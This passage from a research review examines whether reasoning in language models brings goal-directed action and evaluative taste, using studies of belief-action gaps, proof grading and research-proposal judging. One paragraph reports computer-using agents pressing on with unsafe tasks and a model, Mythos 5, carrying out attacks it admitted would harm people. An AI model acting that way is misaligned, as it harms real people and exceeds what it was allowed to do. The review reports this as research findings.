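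*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, examined what reasoning adds. The researchers took 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B and estimated where the model represented itself as being and how much it valued each square. The *belief-action gap* is the value the model loses by not taking the best action given its own beliefs. If the best action is worth 1.0 and the model picks one worth 0.6, the gap is 0.4. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its decoded location became less precise as it reasoned, so the improvement did not come from a more precise representation of where it was.

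The size of this improvement is uncertain because the researchers had to infer the model's values from its choices. Their estimates predicted 45.2% of new choices made after reasoning but only 29.2% of those made without it, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. Part of the larger gap before reasoning may therefore come from poor estimates of what the model valued.

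Okcu and colleagues tested this more directly by stopping the model partway through its reasoning and adding a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. The model switched to the suggested action at least 90% of the time when it gave its eventual action a probability below 95%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was above 95%. A neutral sentence changed its preference in 9.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the action, but it does not guarantee a sensible one. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction.

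### Knowing what to do and doing something else

Researchers call this kind of failure the "knowing-doing gap". Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues measured it in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) with a *bandit* problem, in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons that pay out at different, unknown average rates. The player has to divide its presses between the button that has paid best so far and others that might be better.

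A standard method called UCB ("upper confidence bound") gives each button a score equal to its average payout plus a bonus that is larger the less often the player has pressed it. The player then presses the button with the highest score. The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and made the "greedy" choice, the best-scoring button among those it had already tried, 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction).

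Training can narrow the gap. After Schmied and colleagues trained smaller Gemma models with reinforcement learning, the models tried more of the buttons. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three buttons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, acted on its correct calculations 41.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a model trained as a paper-reading agent. Both rarely calculated correctly, so most of their failures were reasoning failures.

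*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests another cause: models find it hard to act randomly even when they know the best policy is random. This difficulty may matter in games where a predictable player loses, but it doesn't explain the Gemma result, because UCB picked out a single button.

Reasoning models seem to have a smaller gap between judgment and action, at least on simple decisions. One test in *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared whether models recognised that a task needed an external tool with whether they called it. The gap was measured as the percentage of cases in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the percentage in which it did the reverse. It was 42.58 for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons before answering. However, every task in this test needed a tool, so a model could also have closed the gap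 by calling tools indiscriminately.

Newer models still fail when a decision has consequences over many weeks. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Costs depended on six hidden conditions, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, which the models had to infer from noisy reports. Every week, each model placed an order and explained what it thought was happening, which let the researchers grade its diagnosis separately from its costs.

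They scored costs with a formula much like Everitt's:

skill = (simple rule's cost − model's cost) / (simple rule's cost − reference cost)

The simple rule keeps stock near a fixed level and ignores the reports. The reference program receives the same reports as the model, calculates the probability of each hidden condition, and picks the cheapest of several actions. In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude's skill was (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932), or about 0.26.

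| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models noticed most problems, usually within a week. But two of them did worse on average than a rule that ignored the reports. Some failures were underreactions. In 87% of the runs with a spike in freight prices, GPT-5.4 never used the option to fix its freight rate, even though it mentioned the spikes. DeepSeek overreacted to a two-week canal closure, ordering 80 units when customers were buying about 20 a week and 117 were already on the way.

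These results show a gap between diagnosis and action, but it may not be a gap between reasoning and goal-directedness, because working out how much to order when a port is congested is itself a difficult reasoning problem. In the $8,539 run, Claude diagnosed the congestion correctly but stopped ordering because it counted 104 units in transit, many of them stuck behind the blocked port, as stock it could rely on. That looks more like a planning mistake than a lack of effort. The reference program also had the exact probabilities that governed the simulation, while the models had only a description in words. Applying Everitt's method here would require testing whether each model could calculate a good order when that was its whole task.

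Deb and Krishnan also found that, in runs with long disruptions, the importer ran short of stock in 34–43% of the weeks that models diagnosed correctly. Every model ran short more often in weeks when it noticed the problem than in weeks when it missed it, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. The shortage rate therefore reflects how severe the problems were as well as how the models responded.

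Declining to act can also be sensible. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1–9.1% of cases, models had the relevant knowledge about a cancer patient's care but did not commit to a decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate, but only because it committed more readily, and it was often wrong. In a hospital, recommending a second opinion may serve the patient better than committing to a decision.

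An agent can also pursue its goal too hard. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-using agents on tasks that were unsafe, infeasible or otherwise unreasonable. On average, the agents showed an intention to press on in 80.8% of cases. Two small models seemed safer because they completed few of the harmful tasks, but they had formed the intention in 84.4% and 88.8% of cases and mostly lacked the skill to carry it out. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), conducted for the UK AI Security Institute, found that Mythos 5, a more capable model, frequently went ahead with an attack even where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people.

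### Long tasks with the plan supplied

A model may know the plan, follow it faithfully and still fail because it makes a slip along the way. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and one error ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. The number of steps a model can complete half the time is then

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

This gives about 69 steps for a model that gets 99% of steps right and about 693 for one that gets 99.9% right. A gain in accuracy that hardly shows on a test of single steps can make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

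Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this ability separately from planning and knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model never had to decide what to do next or recall anything from its training.

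Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

The errors also became more frequent as the task went on, which the simple formula does not allow for. One cause was the growing length of the conversation. To look for another, the researchers made a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did on the hundredth turn. The researchers call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that it happens because models learn in pre-training to continue the patterns in a text. Very large models handled long conversations well if the history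 was correct, but past errors still made them perform worse.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, however, were equally accurate on the hundredth turn whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of continuing a pattern. They also worked out each new turn without referring back to their earlier answers, which may have helped. Removing the earlier history reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models too, so at least some of the benefit may come from the model's input and not from a stronger tendency to pursue the goal.

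Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, a model with 670 billion parameters, could not manage more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, handled more than 100. Among the other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Grok 4 handled 384, Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. All of these models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the limits of current models.

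The improvement suggests that reasoning and agency are partly linked, since a system that loses its place after 15 steps cannot pursue a goal for long, however strongly its training inclines it to. But adding up numbers is much simpler than most long projects, where an agent may have to revise its plan as circumstances change. The test also counts a run as a failure after one mistake, even if the model later corrects it. In real work, an agent that notices and fixes its mistakes can finish a job that the formula predicts it would almost always fail.

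## Does being able to solve a problem bring the ability to judge a solution?

An agent has to judge its own work to notice and fix its mistakes. This takes evaluative taste when no quick, definite check exists. Tasks with right answers are a simpler place to start, because researchers can mark a model's judgements as strictly as its solutions. If skill at solving problems doesn't bring skill at judging solutions even on these tasks, we have less reason to expect reasoning ability to bring taste.

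### Why checking should be easier

Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while, but confirming that 89 × 97 works takes only seconds. The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. The factoring example shows a computational gap. A factual gap exists when a model can confirm that Paris is the capital of France but cannot name the capital when asked. An aesthetic gap is like that of a reader who recognises great prose but can't write it.

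A checker can make two kinds of mistake, so researchers measure both the share of correct solutions it accepts and the share of flawed solutions it rejects. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two shares. *Balanced F1* is their harmonic mean, 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), which is low if either share is low. For example, a checker that accepts 90% of correct solutions but rejects only 30% of flawed ones has a balanced accuracy of 60% and a balanced F1 of 45%.

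A language model might still find checking hard. Checking a product takes one multiplication, but checking a proof means following every step, and one missing case can invalidate it. Models also learn mainly by producing text, which gives them less practice at finding faults in it. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) includes a word problem in which Sara earns $4 for each time she mows a lawn after the first four. The checker copied out this condition correctly, then accepted a solution that included pay for every mowing.

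### Production ahead of understanding

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models learn to produce expert-like work without the understanding that a person would need to produce it. The study compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on two versions of the same language tasks: writing an answer and choosing the best answer from a list. Paid workers did the choosing version. The human score for writing came from the workers' ratings of answers that people had already written for the datasets. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat the humans at writing answers but did worse than them at choosing.

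The models' choices were also fragile. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the wrong options were off topic, but did so only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. In another case, it wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

These results are consistent with the idea that checking is easier than producing, because they make a different comparison. The generation-verification gap is between a model's checking and its own production, whereas West and colleagues compared models with people. A model can check better than it produces and still check worse than a person who produces equally good work. The models West and colleagues tested are also very old now, and some of the tasks, such as continuing a conversation, have no single right answer.

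### Facts

Davidson and colleagues studied when the gap appears by teaching eight open models facts that they could not already have known. One was that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The researchers trained the models on paraphrases of these facts and tested them throughout training.

The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. Further training generally closed this gap, though it persisted throughout in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. Training on unrelated facts then reopened the gap, because the models' ability to produce the original facts declined faster than their ability to confirm them. When the researchers trained the models on a changed answer to a question, the models produced only the new answer but confirmed both the old and the new.

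Commercial models show a similar pattern with real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 about lottery numbers, basketball scores and closing values of the S&P 500 between 2002 and 2024. The models could neither produce nor confirm the most obscure facts. They could confirm but not produce many of the better-known ones, and could do both for the best known.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, for an average accuracy of 84%. Random guessing would average 50%, so on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection, its checking accuracy is (0.84 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.68. This is still above its 0.50 for producing scores, which needs little correction because a model can rarely guess the right score.

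For facts, the separation between producing and checking seems to be temporary and to depend on how often a model has encountered the fact. But recalling a score takes very little reasoning, and raising the models' reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how well they produced facts or to their overall accuracy at checking them. Mathematical arguments are a better test of whether reasoning brings judgement.

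### How difficulty changes the link

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared solving and judging in 15 models, most of them small. It tested them on 2,347 mathematics problems and on questions about general knowledge and logic. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the average success rate across all the models measured the problem's difficulty. Every model then judged solutions from all 15 models without seeing the right answers.

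Better solvers were generally better checkers. The link was strongest on medium problems, where 40–50% of attempts succeeded and the correlation between solving and judging was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, with success rates of 10–30%, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% however good the checker was at solving. On easy problems, judging improved steadily until the checker's own success rate reached about 90%, after which small gains in solving brought large gains in judging. The paper's introduction instead reports this threshold for hard problems, which contradicts its detailed results.

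The abilities to solve and to judge are linked partly because checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In the hard set, 39.1% of rejections of correct solutions involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. A weak solver will therefore reject some correct solutions because they don't match its own wrong answer.

How well a model judges a solution also depends on which model wrote it. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, while strong models tend to build a consistent argument on an early mistake. If each new generation of models makes subtler mistakes, models' checking has to improve just to catch the same share of them, which could keep the gap from closing.

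### Checking olympiad proofs step by step

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested stronger models on harder material, using 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads and 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions and found that 58% were correct.

Each of the three models then checked its own solutions. On nearly every problem, it judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, so a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

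I think this comparison favours checking more than it appears to. Suppose 60% of a model's steps are correct. If it accepts every step without reading it, it will agree with the experts on 60% of them, so its checking rate will equal its solving rate. To seem better at checking, it only has to catch a few errors without rejecting many correct steps. The experts also marked a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so a single mistake could lower the solving rate a lot.

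Balanced F1 avoids this problem because a checker that accepts everything scores zero. On this measure, GPT-5 scored 86% at judging individual steps, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60% and GPT-4.1 scored 25%. The weakest checkers accepted almost every step. The ranking roughly followed how well the models solve hard problems, so a checker may need some minimum level of solving ability.

Raising the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high also increased its balanced F1 from 61% to 75%. A majority vote of up to 16 quick judgements by a smaller version, gpt-oss-20B, was barely better than a single judgement. Checking a long argument seems to require working through it carefully, which is much the same skill as writing one.

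### Lenient grading of written proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared how human experts and models grade proofs in university mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems, which 48 experts and seven models then graded. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the most reliable of the seven models, passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed.

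A similar pass rate does not mean similar judgement. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, which is close to the experts' rate, but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It failed 12.3% of the good proofs and passed 39.6% of the bad ones:

0.677 × (1 − 0.123) + 0.323 × 0.396 ≈ 0.722

The errors also varied by field. The models often graded too generously in combinatorics, where a proof may need a new construction. In complex analysis, some graded more harshly than the experts, probably because they penalised proofs for omitting standard steps that a specialist would leave out. Two of the weaker graders gave higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. More detailed grading instructions hardly changed how closely GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts.

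Other instructions can help more. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that checkers often repeated a proof's faulty reasoning, or silently filled in a missing argument and then accepted the proof. They searched for prompts to prevent this. In one, they told the checker to repair the proof and then reject it if the repairs were more than trivial. With a set of 12 prompts, gpt-oss-120B found all but 3 of the errors in 140 flawed proofs.

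This does not show that the model could judge proofs almost perfectly, because an error counted as found if the model caught it with any one of the 12 prompts, and some of the prompts led it to reject many correct proofs. But combining a second set of strict and general prompts by vote raised the balanced accuracy of small models by up to 9.1 percentage points. Some of the poor judgement in earlier tests therefore came from models failing to use an ability they already had.

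### Does judging catch up in newer models?

Models have continued to get better at solving problems. In *TCS-BENCH* (2026), which tests whether models can prove results from recent research in theoretical computer science, the strongest model scored 71%. The best evidence on whether their ability to judge solutions has kept pace comes from *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 11 model configurations on the same 31 doctoral-level problems. Each configuration first wrote its own proofs, then judged 91 existing ones. It received credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if its explanation also agreed well enough with the experts'.

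| Model | Proofs written correctly | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 for judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 62% | 53% | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 96% | 47% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 68% | 63% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 82% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 96% | 32% | 49% |

Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between writing proofs and overall judging was only 0.21, but the correlations were stronger when rejecting flawed proofs and accepting correct ones were measured separately. Models that wrote better proofs were much better at rejecting flawed ones (0.78) but tended to be worse at accepting correct ones (−0.49). In a larger set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious error.

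GPT-5.5 was better than GLM-5.2 at writing proofs but worse at judging a sample of 91 proofs. If this result were reliable, it would be a double dissociation, which no single underlying ability could explain. But the sample is small, and on the full set of 888 proofs GPT-5.5 was slightly better at judging too (65% against 63%).

Kong and colleagues also point out that GPT-5.5 seldom made structural errors, such as leaving an argument incomplete, but often missed them in other models' proofs. Structural errors accounted for 2 of its 94 failed attempts to write a proof and 25 of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the number of structural errors it missed depends partly on how many those proofs contained.

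A better explanation of the results may be that judging a proof requires both finding the gaps and deciding which of them matter. The ability to find gaps seems to improve as a model gets better at solving problems. Deciding which gaps matter depends on the standards of a mathematical community, and a model can be too strict or too lenient by those standards. Researchers could separate the two abilities by asking each model how likely a proof is to be correct, then comparing models at the same level of strictness.

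Giving the judge a correct solution is another way to test how much judging depends on the ability to solve the problem. Naik and colleagues found that, without a correct solution, small open models were up to about 10 percentage points less accurate as judges than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, supplied one and found no such gap. The open model gpt-oss-120B agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions on 87.5% of 200 proofs, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The two studies used different sets of models and proofs, but the contrast suggests that a correct solution gives weak solvers information they can't work out themselves.

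Giving models a correct solution does not make them grade as reliably as experts, however. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models for grades from 0 to 7 and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. In the main comparison, no model reached 0.70 even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. The test used only 48 solutions, containing errors that people had planted.

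The link between solving and judging may extend beyond mathematics. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested this on tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made 32 attempts at each task, and several models tried to pick a successful one. As in Everitt's measure of goal-directedness, 0% meant picking at random and 100% meant picking a successful attempt whenever there was one. On one benchmark, the large model GLM-5.2 scored 65%, while the small models scored 41–45%. The small models could often produce a successful attempt given enough tries, but were much worse at recognising it.

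Training can make a weak solver a better judge. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which had written correct proofs for only 17% of their doctoral-level problems, on experts' assessments of proofs. Its balanced F1 on 94 new proofs rose from 61.5% to 79.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6%, although it had written correct proofs for 49% of the doctoral-level problems. Some of the trained model's gain probably came from learning how strict the experts were. Testing the proofs it writes after training would show whether its solving had also improved.

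As models get better at solving problems, they also get better at finding errors, but not reliably better at deciding which errors matter. That second ability is closer to taste.

Miranda (2026) objects in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* that proof grading measures a skill mathematicians will soon not need. If a model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step with certainty. This is a good reason not to rely on models as graders, but it doesn't change what the grading experiments show about how solving and judging are related. Miranda adds that Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the theorem the mathematician had in mind. Someone still has to judge that, without a program to check the answer.

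## Can models tell good work from bad when there is no answer key?

Scientists already ask AI systems for judgements that no program can check. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. When these academics were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. A researcher who follows bad advice from the model may waste months of work.

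Without an answer key, researchers usually compare a model's judgement with that of experts. This works only if the experts agree with one another, but they often disagree.

### How TASTE turns opinions into a test

To build the TASTE benchmark, Baig and colleagues started from 93 project proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what question might have prompted each one. One question was what research would help when defences against malicious instructions do well on benchmarks but fail in real use. They added some questions of their own and ended up with 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a series of filters, most of which used Opus 4.6 as the grader, cut these to three per question, leaving 135 in total.

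Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1, for typical language-model output, to 5, for an idea worthy of a full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. For each question, four of them scored the proposals alone, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The two pairs never discussed the proposals with each other, so Baig and colleagues could check each pair's scores against the other's.

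| Preferences | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

The researchers' first preferences agreed barely more often than they would by chance, and discussion alone didn't help. Agreement rose clearly above chance only for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion, and the 83% figure comes from just 18 comparisons.

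Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from these rarer, clearer preferences. They kept a pair of proposals if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores after discussion. To get enough pairs, they also compared proposals written for different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final 92 pairs cover 50 proposals.

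The human score of 77% is an estimate, because often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. When the researcher who supplied the label had scored proposal A above proposal B, Baig and colleagues picked a random member of the other discussion pair for each proposal, and counted the label as confirmed if A's score was again higher. They dropped ties. Two people may use a five-point scale differently, so this method probably underestimates agreement a little. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals. The estimate also depends on which pairs they removed to limit repeats, and it ranged from 70% to 82% when they removed pairs at random.

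### How the models did on TASTE

Each model read two proposals and the researchers' instructions, then estimated how likely a particular researcher was to prefer the first. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 (59%) and Grok 4.5 (58%). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. Newer and stronger models did not reliably do better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, while Claude Opus 5, released nine months later, scored 51%.

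This ranking is weak evidence of ability. If 19 people, one for each model Baig and colleagues tested, answered all 92 questions by tossing coins, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one would score 60%. The result for reasoning effort is somewhat better evidence that Fable 5 has a real, if modest, ability. Its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately instead of comparing two. No other model improved in both versions of the test. Still, a 12-point gain means only about 11 more pairs judged correctly.

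The models made two main kinds of error. The first was sensitivity to order. Swapping the two proposals shifted the worst-affected model's probability for the same proposal by an average of 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders, which should cancel much of the effect, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended to score lower.

The other error was paying too much attention to the question that prompted a proposal. Researchers and models had the same instructions, which were to judge the ideas on their merits because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. Yet when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on which one answered it better. Fable 5 judged 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions correctly, but only 31% of the 18 pairs with the same question.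 Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, or about three pairs each. Some of the poor scores on TASTE therefore come from failing to follow an instruction rather than failing to recognise good research.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models considered more novel, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. The models' own preferences followed their judgments of importance and had almost nothing to do with novelty. Those importance judgments were only weakly related to the researchers' preferences. So the models could detect a quality associated with expert approval but gave it little weight. Models that grade proofs have similar trouble deciding which gaps matter.

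TASTE may also exaggerate the gap between models and people. Opus 4.6 helped select the proposals, so it had removed many that a model would recognise as bad. The remaining comparisons may therefore be unusually hard for models. The gap also depends on four proposals that appear in ten pairs each. Without them, the human estimate falls to 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, although only 52 pairs are left.

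### Proposing research

A model that can't pick the better of two proposals might still write a good one. In December 2025 Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in the first selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. They had chosen the two from 40, and they didn't tell the selectors that a model had written them. Nobody noticed, and the proposals came 37th and last out of 74.

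Zhong and colleagues tested model proposals on a much larger scale with IdeaTaste, which compares them with later human papers. Six models, most of them small or cheap, wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. The human papers dated from January to August 2026.

Zhong and colleagues first compared the literature cited. If two documents cite 30 works each and share ten, they cite 50 different works, so their overlap is 10/50, or 20%. The benchmark matches each proposal with the closest human paper and each human paper with the closest proposal, then combines the average scores from the two directions. Ideas are harder to compare, so a language model summarised each document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A second model judged which parts matched, and rare matches counted for more.

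To set a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with one another. The models reached about 26% of that baseline for citations and 18% for ideas. Human papers seldom match one another either, and scored only 11–14% for ideas, so the models' raw score for ideas was about 2%.

The models' proposals came closer to human papers on what to study than on how to study it. One paper, for example, addressed a type of large model that activates only some of its components for each word and loses time fetching those that aren't in fast memory. Its method was to train the model to reuse components it had recently loaded. An AI proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and predict which components it would need next. The benchmark counts the AI's approach as a miss, but it isn't obviously a worse idea.

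Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 documents, half proposals and half 2026 papers, without revealing the source. The average overall rating was 39 out of 100 for proposals and 49 for papers. The difference was small for presentation and largest for expected success, where proposals scored 50 and papers 71. Proposals with no human counterpart scored lowest on expected success. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were mostly weak ideas, not good ones people had overlooked.

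That conclusion fits the averages, but similarity to human research is still a poor measure of a model's taste. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models and received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and received the highest ratings, with an average of 47, close to that of the human papers. Each model's average comes from only 16 proposals, so the order may not be reliable. The comparison with human papers also favours people, because they have usually found out that an idea works before they publish it. The reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so they may have marked them down for that.

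### Better designs than questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) separated choosing a question from designing a study. They gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder. Each model wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. PhD candidates and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which. For each pair, they chose which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

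Before 2026, the models' designs were usually worse than Snyder's, and GPT-4's won only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the effect of the policy from other differences between the states. From January 2026, almost all new models beat Snyder on design. They had started to look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance determines who is affected. But most of them still lost to Snyder on the importance of their questions.

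Models improved a great deal at designing studies that isolate a cause, which is largely a reasoning problem, but much less at choosing questions worth answering, which takes a broader kind of taste. Because the same graders judged both qualities in the same proposals, this is a clearer sign than anything in TASTE that reasoning and taste can develop separately.

The second measurement has a serious problem, however, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a political science question may be partly a "relational good", something people value because a person made it. If so, models would have no fixed target to aim at. But if the graders had disagreed at random, the models would have won about half the time, and they won less often. Either the human graders shared a weak preference that shows up only over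 many comparisons, or the AI graders produced much of the result. Snyder also had an advantage, since the comparison set his best-known work from a long career against whatever a model wrote when asked.

Zhong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models find suitable problems more easily than suitable approaches. The two results may be compatible. Zhong and colleagues tested mostly cheap models, while the good designs in SnyderBench came from the newest frontier models. The two tests also judge problems differently. In IdeaTaste, a model gets credit for working on a problem that other people are working on. In SnyderBench, the model's question has to seem more important than one that made a leading scholar's reputation, so a model could easily meet IdeaTaste's standard and still fall short of this one.

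### Stories and posters

No later experiment can show whether a judgement about fiction was right. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) used a rank correlation to compare a model's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings on 11 qualities. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0 means that the model and the people put about half of the story pairs in the same order, and 0.30 means about 65%. Only one quality, elaboration, had a correlation above 0.30. For surprise it was 0.01, so the model's ratings were no help in predicting which stories people would find surprising.

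Such low figures are hard to interpret if readers also disagree with one another, because no judge could then match them all. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) avoided this problem because its two human annotators gave very similar scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with them more closely than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o also tended to rate model-written texts above human ones. Both models are old, but the difference between them shows how much a result can depend on the judging model.

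That is a concern for *DesignTaste*, which relies on one AI judge. It used 403 briefs based on award-winning posters, packaging, books and other work. Each brief gave a design's purpose but left its appearance open. For example, one asked for a poster encouraging people to join a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal. Six image models each produced a design for every brief, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored their designs and the winning works on five qualities.

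All six models scored below the award winners on originality, by 4 to 16 points out of 100, but all six beat the winning posters on visual organisation, which includes spacing and contrast. Only one model, ArtArk, beat the award winners overall, by 1.4 points on posters and 0.4 on the other designs. Originality makes up 30% of the overall score. If it made up 44%, ArtArk would lose in both categories, so its overall lead depends on the weight the researchers chose for originality.

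As in SnyderBench, the models carried out their ideas well, but the ideas were less distinctive. However, *DesignTaste* reports no check of the judge's scores against those of human designers, and AI judges may just favour tidy layouts. The benchmark's code is also in an online account called ArtArk-AI, which suggests a connection with the winning model. The overall ranking is weak evidence until professional designers repeat the scoring, though a judge biased towards AI images would make the originality result more convincing.

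### High scores without taste

A model can pass some tests of taste without having any. Wu, Zeng and colleagues examined their own pilot in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026). Three experts had chosen the better item in each of 250 pairs, which included posters, logos, book covers and code samples. The better item came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always chose the first item would have scored 0.956. A program that searched the file names for telltale words would have scored 0.912.

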